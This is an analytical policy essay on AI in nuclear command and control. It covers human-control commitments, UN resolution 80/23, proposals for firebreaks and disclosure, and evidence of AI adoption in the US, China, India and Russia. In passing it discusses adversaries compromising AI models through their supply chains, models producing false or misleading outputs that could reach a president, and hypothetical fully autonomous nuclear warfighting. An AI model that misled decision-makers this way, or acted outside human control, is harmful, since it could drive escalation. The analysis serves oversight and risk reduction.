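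Ford is much more doubtful about AI. He thinks escalation depends on leaders' hopes, fears, moral judgements and assumptions about the world, and he doubts that anyone can automate its management, "even with really good AI". Peters asks only for a forecast, so they disagree less than it might seem. But Ford's reasons still count against the forecast, because the model would have to represent the same hopes and fears.

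Vaddi takes a position between them. In government he helped teams write scenarios and plans for possible crises, which took a lot of human work. He thinks AI might provide a decent starting point, but that people should then take over because people on both sides will make the decisions. This use seems easier to justify than Peters's percentages, since a planner can benefit from learning about a possibility she had overlooked even if she doesn't know how likely it is.

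### Watching the networks for intruders

In his statement, Cotton also proposes using AI to help defend NC3 networks. Such monitoring software typically learns normal patterns of activity and flags departures for staff to investigate. Strategic Command was leading a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, ordered by Congress, to bring standard monitoring to NC3 sites and platforms regardless of their hardware. Cotton gave no results from the pilot, so improved detection remains an expectation.

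An AI detector that works would directly reduce the danger of an attack on nuclear command systems. This is difficult because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless events. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, 99% of them false.

False alerts mostly waste time in calm periods, but Ford points out that they could be dangerous in a crisis. Leaders who wrongly believed that an adversary had begun to attack their NC3 might feel they had to use their weapons or lose them. Missing a real attack could mean defeat. He worries that stability would come to depend on the error rates of competing AI tools, with one side's used to break in and the other's used to detect intrusions.

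The defensive tools also need protection. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) urged the military to adopt advanced AI quickly for cyber defence, but warned that adversaries could compromise models at every point in their supply chains, from training data to deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that better detection in general could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments manage automation bias, false output from models and exploitable software flaws.

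### What happens to the time saved

Mineiro and Vaddi both argue that faster analysis would give a president longer to think. In the case of a missile warning, the argument is simple subtraction:

time to decide = flight time − time for detection, assessment and briefing − time to send and carry out an order

If a president now has ten minutes to decide, software that shortens the assessment by two minutes would leave twelve. Vaddi says the extra minutes could help a president choose between attacking at once, waiting out the incoming strike and doing something else. Faster software can save only so much time, because a radar can't confirm a satellite's report until the missile flies into the radar's view.

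The main reply is that a military may use the time AI saves to respond sooner. Peters's own article, drawing on Shanahan, warns that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Cotton says in his statement that he wants AI to accelerate human decision-making and modernised NC3 to "expand Presidential decision space". These aims are compatible only if the steps before the decision get faster and the decision itself does not.

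The argument that AI gives leaders extra time is fairly strong when a missile is already in flight. The flight time sets the deadline, so a faster assessment leaves more time to decide, though advisers could still press the president to choose early. A slow crisis has no such deadline. If staff need two hours to prepare an option, the president and advisers have two hours to reconsider the request. If the option arrives in two minutes, they lose that time unless someone deliberately preserves it. Ford describes how armed forces in a conventional war compete to observe, decide and act faster than their opponents, and this competition would push leaders to use the saved time to act sooner.

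A rule could protect the pause, for example by requiring a minimum period for discussion when no attack is under way. Cotton's hours and minutes illustrated what he would like to have and were not measurements, so they don't show how much time a president would gain.

### Where supporters draw the line

People who support AI tools in nuclear systems may still oppose automated launch. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and joined Vaddi on ChinaTalk, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects large benefits for early warning. But he insists that the president must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He thinks removing people from that decision would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit, since the American system already has backups in case an attack kills the country's leaders.

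McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons have been launched, AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including further nuclear use. He does not propose this, and for the foreseeable future he would be comfortable with a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

Vaddi says that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision, which draws on a president's experience and feelings as well as analysis. But he asks whether, perhaps 30 years from now, one presidential approval might be enough for autonomous systems to attack their assigned targets. He leaves the question open and notes that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today.

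Ford goes furthest, seeing "some logic" in fully autonomous nuclear warfighting in a single situation, when an all-out nuclear war has already begun and one side is trying to destroy the other's remaining weapons before the other side can fire them. He argues that the task would then be mostly mechanical and speed would matter most. He compares it to the automatic guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. He acknowledges that this would break with the Biden–Xi statement. He expects autonomous machines to perform badly at deterring a war or controlling its escalation.

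None of these limits addresses the concern about false information. Vaddi agrees that a president needs reliable information and reports the concern that AI agents would give adversaries new ways to plant falsehoods. He considers this a new form of an old problem and thinks scholars may have focused on it too much, since AI is entering nuclear decision support slowly and in limited ways. That reason would be weaker if governments adopted the uses he recommends.

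McGuire replies that AI can also detect misinformation, pointing out that the chatbot Grok quickly identifies many false claims on social media. A chatbot can compare a public claim with other public sources, but a claim that an adversary has loaded warheads at a closed base may rest on a single report, with no other source to compare it with.

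## The view that limits must cover information as well as launch

Supporters of AI tools mostly agree that a person must make the decision to launch. Some analysts and campaigners want governments to also limit the use of AI in producing the summaries, assessments and options that reach that person. Most would set limits function by function, so a state might allow AI in maintenance but restrict it in drafting strike options. Others would ban AI from certain nuclear tasks completely.

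Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, and how far each one extends depends on its wording. The hypothetical warhead report can be used to test them. In that case, an analyst asked a language model for a summary, the model left out a caveat, and the error reached the president. The test must check both whether a promise covers such a summary and whether the analyst broke it, because the analyst might keep even a promise that covers the summary.

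### "Informing and executing"

The broadest wording dates from July 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The paper doesn't mention AI, as Shanahan points out, but its promise of human control applies to any technology. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* contains a nearly identical commitment about the president's decisions.

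The promise plausibly covers the summary in the warhead case, because an intelligence summary informs a decision. But it may not require much of the analyst. It applies to "critical" actions, and someone with forty reports to read can't know which one the president will rely on a week later. It also requires human "control and involvement". The analyst chose the tool, received the summary and passed it on, so she broke the promise only if "control" means comparing the summary with the original, which is unclear from the wording.

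In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a security researcher at Stanford University, shows that having a human in the loop can guarantee little. He imagines software that handles every step from the satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation, with no human involved until the national leader reads it. The leader is technically in the loop but can judge the recommendation only from the software's output. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which he accepts lack firm definitions but thinks at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do.

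He applies similar reasoning to the false alarm of November 1979, when a recorded attack scenario got into the American warning system. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic recording supplies the data that a real attack would. In his view, only someone who could look beyond that data would have recognised the mistake. (An AI with its own direct link to the radars might have done better, since they had no missiles to track.)

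The United States has used the "informing" wording inconsistently since 2022. American officials included it in the first draft of their 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines for governments to endorse, but then removed it. Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither he nor Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) explains why.

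Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. He also quotes the United States' report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which includes a promise to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use. The new wording keeps "informing" after a change of administration but omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the 2022 version. Read strictly, the 2022 version requires a human at every critical step, while one human somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 version. The drafters may have omitted the phrase only to shorten the sentence.

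### Promises about the decision alone

Other commitments are narrower. Shanahan describes the Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024 as covering both the authorisation and the execution of a launch, but the published accounts of the meeting mention only the decision. According to the American account, Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account, which Lin quotes, adds "instead of AI". Neither sentence covers a summary written before the decision. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which might apply to a summarising tool but sets no rule for one.

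In 2024 defence legislation, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This policy would stop software from turning a presidential order into a launch without human action, but it does not address why the president gave the order.

In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised to keep human "political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI in strategic systems. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That wording is broad, but it would be hard to show that any particular use of AI had violated it. In October 2026 India's representative told a UN committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls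 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle he stated covers only the final decision.

### The United Nations resolution

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a broader text in October 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. None of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore supported the resolution, which is not legally binding on them.

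In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs" and about distortions in the setting in which leaders decide. Those phrases describe the warhead case well, but the operative paragraphs, which set out what states should do, concern only NC3 systems. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own, and to report voluntarily on carrying out those policies. Whether these provisions cover a summary written at an intelligence agency depends on the definition of NC3. The American definition includes people and procedures, but the resolution refers to "systems".

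A state could vote against the resolution and still support human control. France and Britain both opposed it, although its preamble cites their own promise on "informing and executing". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection to the "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The American delegation was objecting to a separate resolution on military AI in general, but the association sees the vote on NC3 as consistent with that objection.

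UN members and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI more broadly. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices, and Kimball considers the discussions inconclusive. The Assembly also put AI in NC3 on the provisional agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

The table compares the main texts.

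| Text | What it keeps under human control | Would it cover an AI-written intelligence summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the UK and the US (2022) | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Probably, if the summary proves critical, but reading it and passing it on may count as control |
| US political declaration (2023) | Nothing specifically nuclear | Only through general duties of responsible use, and only if the tool counts as military |
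| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, apart from a general call for prudence |
| US defence legislation (2024) | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 (2025) | NC3 systems | Only if "systems" includes the people and procedures around them |
| US report to the NPT conference (2026) | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably, but one person in the process may be enough |

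### Lin's five principles

Lin does not think a single rule for "AI in nuclear weapons" makes sense. At one extreme, a computer would decide to launch, which he says nobody seriously proposes. At the other, an officer writes a report in a word processor that suggests how to finish a word. That is AI too, and nobody objects to it. He offers five principles for judging the uses in between:

1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
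2. Governments should judge AI together with the rest of a state's nuclear posture. An erroneous warning is more dangerous to a state with vulnerable missiles in silos, for example, because its leaders may feel they have to launch before the missiles are destroyed.
3. States are very unlikely to agree on acceptable international limits, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
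5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It could flag worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons for human review, or help to confirm their identity at the door.

Under the fourth principle, Lin considers a use of AI less risky when a mistake would have small consequences, when companies already pursue something similar, and when people have time to review the output and clear facts to check it against. Risk is also lower when the rest of the system works without the AI and an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails. The more of these conditions a use meets, the easier it is to justify, though Lin warns that they measure different things and don't add up to a single score.

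A summarising tool does well on this list on a quiet day, because companies sell such tools, the analyst has time to open the original report, and she can do her job without the software. In the second week of a crisis, a mistake by the same tool could be disastrous, and she may have no time to check. An agency that applied Lin's conditions only once, before buying the software, would miss this change. It would have to decide in advance which uses to suspend when a crisis begins. Even then, the original report would show only whether the summary was faithful to it, not whether the adversary had really loaded its warheads.

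Lin's doubts about verification are hard to answer. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't see what software a computer runs. On-site inspectors would need to examine the running code, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. Limits on AI in intelligence summaries would be even harder to verify, because an inspector would find only ordinary office software.

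But the lack of verification matters less for some limits than for others. A state that gives up AI for tracking enemy submarines loses an advantage if its rival cheats, while one that makes its analysts check AI summaries protects its own president from error whatever the rival does. Those checks take time, which could tempt a government to relax the rule if it believed that a rival was moving faster.

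### Barriers against drift

Even a careful approval can become outdated if people find new uses for a tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls this "function creep". The paper grew out of a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists and contains five policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse. To limit function creep, one option would have agencies start with bounded uses such as maintenance, logistics and image sorting, and create "firebreaks" that require new review, testing and policy authorisation before a support tool takes on a more sensitive function.

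Suppose an air force adopts a model that predicts when missile parts will fail. Planners later use its predictions to estimate each weapon's reliability, one of the inputs to damage expectancy. A year later, a colleague connects those estimates to software that ranks strike options. Each step seems small, and nobody has decided that AI should help recommend a nuclear strike. With firebreaks, the second and third steps would each need approval.

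The barrier would do less in the warhead case, where the first tool only summarises reports and never changes its function. Its summary moves into a briefing and then into an adviser's argument. To catch that, an agency would have to control the movement of documents as well as the use of tools. For instance, it could require someone to read the original report before AI-written text enters a briefing on nuclear forces.

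General-purpose chatbots also make compliance harder for staff. A maintenance model has a definable use, but an officer can ask the same chatbot about travel rules and then about how an adversary might react to a strike. An agency cannot run a new review for each question. It could block certain subjects or deny the chatbot access to certain documents, but planners would then lose some of the help that Peters and Vaddi want them to have.

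The Federation of American Scientists' other options would support these barriers:

- Explicit guardrails would deny AI launch authority, define narrow roles for decision-support tools and avoid designs that automatically shorten deliberation. Congress could reinforce them through defence authorization acts and reporting requirements.
- A testing regime designed for nuclear uses would examine false alarms, resistance to manipulation, and the performance of people and software working as a team.
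- Regular channels between AI developers, military operators, national laboratories and outside experts would carry technical briefings and reports of incidents.
- Governments and companies would build shared norms gradually instead of waiting for one institution to regulate everything.

The European Leadership Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are trying to turn such ideas into specific measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes their joint project, which is funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners call existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to have scholars of AI and nuclear operations draw up a menu of policies, test them in tabletop exercises for American conditions, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there. *Firebreaks* does not name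 any measures, so it is too early to judge whether they would cover intelligence work outside NC3.

### Disclosing what AI wrote

Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options would cover the summary. In the warhead case, the adviser would learn from a label that a model had written the text he was about to call confirmation, and he might then ask to see the original. In the reported incident involving the Chinese ship, a label would have shown that a chatbot had helped produce what looked like a standard intelligence report, but not which statement was wrong.

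Staff would struggle to follow the rule as he words it, because an analyst often can't tell whether her work will support a nuclear option. A routine report on launcher movements may become part of a president's briefing days later. The rule would therefore have to cover most intelligence on nuclear-armed states from the start.

If AI helped with nine reports in ten, a rule that broad would label them all, and the label would hardly help an adviser choose which ones to check. Because the rule covers "any use", it would also treat an automatic spelling suggestion the same way as a conclusion that a model wrote. A more useful label would record what the tool did and link each important claim to its source. It would also have to stay with the text when a staff officer copied a paragraph into a briefing. This extra work would reduce the time saved, which is the main reason analysts use these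 tools.

An agency could partly check compliance by comparing the records of its approved tools with what its staff disclosed, but this check would miss an analyst who used an unapproved chatbot on her own phone. The wider study that Shanahan wants would map the influence of AI in conventional systems, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and officials would share the results with civilian and military leaders. This would make the president's advisers less dependent on labels, because an adviser who already knew that a model had sorted the satellite images could question the images without a label.

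### The case for keeping AI out

Advocates of exclusion doubt that reviews and labels are enough when the possible result is a nuclear war. Kimball argues that nobody should tolerate unpredictable software in nuclear operations. He says people are already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few leaders who can order a launch, and that false output from computers would add to the danger. He wants legislation and international agreements. He considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them, and he does not trust companies that profit from AI to restrain themselves.

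Kimball would exclude AI from specific uses rather than ban it entirely. He argues that algorithms that assist early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that military planners should not use AI-assisted software to choose targets, either for nuclear war plans or once a nuclear war has begun. He fears that commanders under pressure would receive a menu of responses from an algorithm. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), he adds that such menus might leave out creative solutions people would think of.

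A ban on AI in targeting would be easier to apply than a case-by-case review, because staff could recognise target selection and know that the rule applied. But it would forbid the tool that Ford wants for revising a prepared plan during a missile warning. Ford expects that tool to leave more room for moral judgement, whereas Kimball thinks it would narrow the choice. Exercises with and without the software could provide some evidence, at least about how officers behave under simulated pressure.

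Physical separation addresses a different danger from the one in the warhead case. It prevents a faulty warning algorithm from launching a missile, but a person can still believe the algorithm and order the launch. Senator Edward Markey's 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, has a similar weakness. It would have denied federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. This would have made the human role a legal requirement, as Kimball wants, but a president who ordered a launch because of a false briefing would not have broken the law.

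The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The participants, who met in July 2026, also want fail-safe reviews of how AI could manipulate nuclear forces. The word "reckless" might make a treaty easier to sign but would make violations hard to prove, since every government could claim that its own integration was careful.

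The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* supports serious consideration of a treaty but warns that negotiating one will take time. Meanwhile, it recommends confidence-building measures such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches and major exercises. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information to reduce the risk of conventional war. Kimball similarly wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the steps they take to reduce the risks. He also calls for independent audits to check that militaries follow best practice. Audits could also reveal embarrassing facts that governments left out of their reports. Auditors with security clearances from their own government could examine far more than foreign inspectors,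 but other states would have to trust their findings.

### Commercial tools outside NC3

Rules for nuclear command systems do not bind everyone whose work influences a nuclear decision. A defence ministry can tell the staff of a warning centre not to use a chatbot, but it can't give that order to an ally's intelligence service or to a company that sells analyses of satellite images. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested that AI companies adopt their own red lines against giving their systems launch authority. Such a rule would not stop an analyst from asking a commercial model to summarise a report on missile launchers, and the request might look like ordinary office work to the company.

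A government could instead put the duty on the people who receive the information. Staff preparing a nuclear briefing might have to establish where each important claim came from, whether AI had altered it, and whether anyone had read the original. Such a rule would work even if the sender had never heard of it, and it would need no agreement with a foreign state. But it would be hardest to follow in an emergency. If an urgent report arrived from an ally with no record of how it was produced, the staff would have to choose between delaying a warning that might be genuine and passing on an unchecked claim.

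## How far AI has already entered

Limits on AI-written information matter most if the people who inform nuclear decisions already use AI. Two well-placed sources seem to disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear decision-making. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that participants in its roundtable regarded AI as already part of "components of NC3 and the nuclear enterprise".

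The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Shanahan was writing about direct integration, and he thought AI would probably reach NC3 itself over the next decade. The roundtable's phrase also covers the wider nuclear enterprise, including the laboratories that maintain warheads. Its report doesn't name any component that contains AI. It lists eight functions that AI could serve, but states that AI systems are in use for only one, situation monitoring, which includes collecting and combining sensor data. For the other seven, it describes what AI may or can do.

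Much of the remaining gap exists because "AI" can mean any software that interprets data or only software that learns from examples.

### Automation in missile warning

Computers have interpreted sensor data for American commanders since the early Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) traces this history. The SAGE air-defence network used computers to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States built between 1957 and 1967, automatically filtered clutter out of radar returns. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites could automatically distinguish the heat of a missile's exhaust from the background.

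For half a century, NC3 has included software that picks out threats for a person to look at. This software counts as AI under a broad definition, but the early systems didn't use machine learning. Engineers wrote their rules, and another engineer could read those rules to find out why a system had raised an alarm. Saalman (2026) makes the same distinction for missiles in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI. The American Minuteman III has a sophisticated guidance system, but it doesn't learn or adapt as an AI system would.

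Machine learning for missile warning has at least reached the testing stage. According to *On the Precipice*, the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that helps distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The Space Force's software for removing false tracks was still in development in 2023. Neither example shows that a machine-learning model now helps determine what the president hears about an attack.

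### NORAD's Pathfinder and its experiments

In April 2022, General Glen VanHerck, who as NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under attack, described a programme that goes further. Pathfinder draws on the North Warning System, a line of radars across Canada and Alaska. FedScoop's *Combatant commander tasked with homeland defense warns of shortage of AI capabilities* reports that NORAD had been processing only about 2% of the radars' data. VanHerck said that Pathfinder was taking all of it, fusing it with the help of machine learning and distributing the results to give decision-makers more time.

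VanHerck described Pathfinder as under way but also said he lacked the AI he needed. The North Warning System watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so Pathfinder is separate from ballistic-missile warning, though the same commander is responsible for both. His remarks are more than four years old, so they don't show what the software does today.

NORAD and US Northern Command, which VanHerck also led, tested similar tools in the Global Information Dominance Experiments. FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats* describes the first three. The first was a tabletop exercise about how commands would work together if they had AI-enabled early warning. The second tested data sharing live, and the third expanded those tests. After a fourth, VanHerck said machine learning could detect changes in an adversary's military posture, such as the movement of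 weapons, and alert American forces.

This last use matters for a slow crisis. But VanHerck did not claim that a model could explain why an adversary had moved its weapons, and he gave no error rates in his accounts of the experiments.

### A plan to combine sensors and intelligence

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026 for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would combine radar data, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, then issue alerts with a confidence score. It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

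The system is only planned, but the request shows what the Pentagon would like to buy. The alerts could go to an analyst involved in each step, a person supervising the process, or an automated workflow. The software would also pass information directly to other machines in command-and-control systems. Nobody can read an intelligence report in five seconds, so a person could check the reasoning only after the alert appeared.

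Military Times describes the project mainly as an aid to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which incoming missiles to shoot down. It doesn't say whether the alerts would also be used for nuclear warning. If they were, one program would handle satellite data, radar data and the intelligence used to interpret them, which could weaken the independence that dual phenomenology relies on.

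### Links with conventional command networks

The Pentagon's largest effort to connect its forces is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It aims to link sensors, weapons and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to use AI to combine their data. *On the Precipice* describes it as focused on conventional operations. The Air Force's related programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, also uses AI, but the Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.

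The separation may not last. Under future designs for CJADC2, AI would combine data from many American and allied radars, including the upgraded early-warning radars that also support nuclear warning, and decide which radars should track a missile. VanHerck's experiments already partly crossed this boundary, since he tested early-warning tools and told reporters, "This is JADC2", using the programme's earlier name.

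### AI inside NC3 itself

The most direct public evidence of AI entering NC3 concerns cybersecurity. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other concerns, but that progress had not stopped. They gave the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity as an example, but didn't make clear whether such tools are in regular service or still being tested.

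A network monitor of this kind could be one of the "components" the roundtable participants had in mind. It would put machine learning inside NC3 under almost any definition, although it would not detect missiles or advise a president.

This also makes Shanahan's statement hard to accept literally. His article quotes Cotton's Senate testimony from six months earlier, in which Cotton also looked for ways to adopt AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Shanahan may have meant that no state intended to give AI a role in judging an attack or ordering a launch, a narrower claim that fits the public evidence better. According to *On the Precipice*, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

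However, officials have considered some sensitive uses. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential uses of AI in several NC3 systems, including the voice conferences that connect the president with military leaders. She gives no evidence that anyone has built AI into these conferences.

The laboratories that maintain American warheads have adopted AI faster. Under a plan that OpenAI made public in January 2025, as many as 15,000 researchers at these and other national laboratories would use its models for science and for nuclear weapons security. The company also planned to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. This supports the roundtable's statement about the "nuclear enterprise", but most of this work has little to do with deciding whether to use a weapon.

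### Intelligence, planning and office tools

Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. A military could therefore give nuclear AI a low priority and still bring AI into nuclear decisions indirectly.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 partly to speed up targeting, is the longest-running example. *On the Precipice* describes it as one of the tools already shaping how military decision-makers interpret complex data. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning. This is good evidence that AI has moved beyond trials in conventional war, but it doesn't show that the same outputs reached anyone preparing nuclear options.

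General-purpose language models have entered government through pilot programs. Saalman describes four initial Pentagon pilots, announced in December 2024 and intended to speed up the adoption of generative AI across 15 uses. The uses ranged from command and control and decision support to software development. By the time Shanahan wrote, agencies across the federal government were piloting such tools, and some had approved models tailored to government work. The reported case of the Chinese ship suggests that at least one military analyst later used a chatbot on secret intelligence.

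In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to accelerate its use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists calls it "AI-First" and notes that it presents adoption as a race. The strategy makes staff more likely to have AI tools, but it doesn't show who uses them or for what.

Rules for nuclear work may have lagged behind. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists. As far as Wolfsthal and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. The policy of keeping a human in the loop doesn't cover which tools an officer uses to prepare a briefing. Wolfsthal spoke four months before the new strategy appeared, and it is unclear from the Federation's short description whether the strategy filled the gap.

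The Pentagon was also in dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CNN reported in late February 2026 that Anthropic faced a Pentagon deadline over AI safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists cites the case as a warning of what can happen when government and industry disagree. The federation's brief account doesn't mention a nuclear scenario, so it is unclear whether one came up in the negotiations. Even if one did, that would not show that staff had used Claude for nuclear work.

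The table sets out the status of each American system and how it fits the competing definitions.

| System | Public status | Who says so | Is it AI in NC3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based missile-warning software | In use since the Cold War, in successive versions | Federation of American Scientists | Only if AI includes software that doesn't learn |
| Pathfinder | Under way in 2022, present status unclear | VanHerck, quoted by FedScoop | Arguably, because it supports NORAD's warning work |
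| Global Information Dominance Experiments | Tested | VanHerck, quoted by FedScoop | No, unless commanders adopted the tools for nuclear warning |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Planned | Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by Military Times | Depends on whether it would feed nuclear warning |
| CJADC2 | In development for conventional forces | Federation of American Scientists | Not formally, though it may share early-warning radars |
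| AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Being introduced, stage unclear | Scharre and Depp in War on the Rocks | Yes |
| AI for intelligence and planning, including Maven | In use for conventional operations | Federation of American Scientists and War on the Rocks | Only if NC3 includes the intelligence that feeds it |
| General-purpose language models | In pilots across federal agencies by 2025 | Shanahan | Depends on who uses them and for what |

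### China

*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both China and the United States as opaque about AI's role in NC3. China publishes much less than the United States about its nuclear command structure, so Saalman relies heavily on technical papers, press reports and company announcements. These sources reveal more about equipment than about how leaders would use it.

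Some of her entries describe what AI could do rather than what China has installed. Her executive summary lists the DF-26 missile among the systems into which China has integrated AI-related functions, but the detailed chapter says only that AI "has the potential to enhance" the guidance of such missiles. The chapter also says that China's bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

The evidence is stronger for surveillance and information work. A unit of China's Strategic Support Force, then the military's space and cyber branch, ordered an intelligent system to process text in several languages. The force reportedly awarded a contract in 2020 for an AI platform to detect cyber threats. Chinese military staff also use the DeepSeek language model for non-combat support, according to press reports that Saalman cites. These tools resemble the American ones that could influence a nuclear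 decision indirectly, but the reports don't connect them to nuclear staff.

In April 2022 China reportedly equipped its Jilin-1 Earth-observation satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95% precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning, about 1 in 20 of the software's identifications would be wrong. The figure doesn't measure how many real objects the software missed, and a model might do worse when an adversary tried to hide its launchers.

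AI may also be entering Chinese early warning. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used it to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Saalman's account contains no evidence that the military has put this research into service. A faulty prediction in an early warning system could matter a great deal, because a report she cites suggests that Chinese nuclear orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units.

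### India and Russia

India's known uses of AI are further from nuclear decision-making. The head of a defence laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline missile production, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. India's Rafale aircraft, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French AI system that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Neither use puts AI into the command system, although faster image processing could affect what commanders believe about a target.

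Indian officials have said little about AI in nuclear decision-making. A 2022 report by India's Department of Defence Production covers many military uses of AI but does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman also says that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to talk to her about the connection between AI and nuclear issues. Their silence could mean that India has no such systems, has secret ones, or wants to avoid international rules.

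Saalman's survey doesn't cover Russia, and most of the other evidence about Russia concerns expectations and motives. *On the Precipice* advises the United States to plan for Russia and China to integrate increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3 systems, but this is a forecast and doesn't show what Russia has already built. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that American progress in tracking mobile missile launchers worried both Russia and China. That worry could encourage Russia to adopt AI for warning or for hiding its forces, but it doesn't show that Russia has done so.

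The United States appears furthest ahead in this comparison partly because it publishes the most. Saalman found that it had the most extensive official coverage of AI and nuclear forces of the three countries she studied, with China a distant second. A secretive state could have more AI in its command system and still leave a shorter public record, so the evidence can't be used to rank states by how deeply AI has entered their nuclear decisions.

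### Who uses a chatbot in the nuclear chain?

The argument that AI enters nuclear decision-making indirectly holds only if the people who prepare intelligence, briefings and plans for nuclear decisions use AI. The American evidence makes this plausible, but none of it shows whether an officer in a warning centre, a planner at Strategic Command or an analyst who follows Russian missile forces uses a language model at work.

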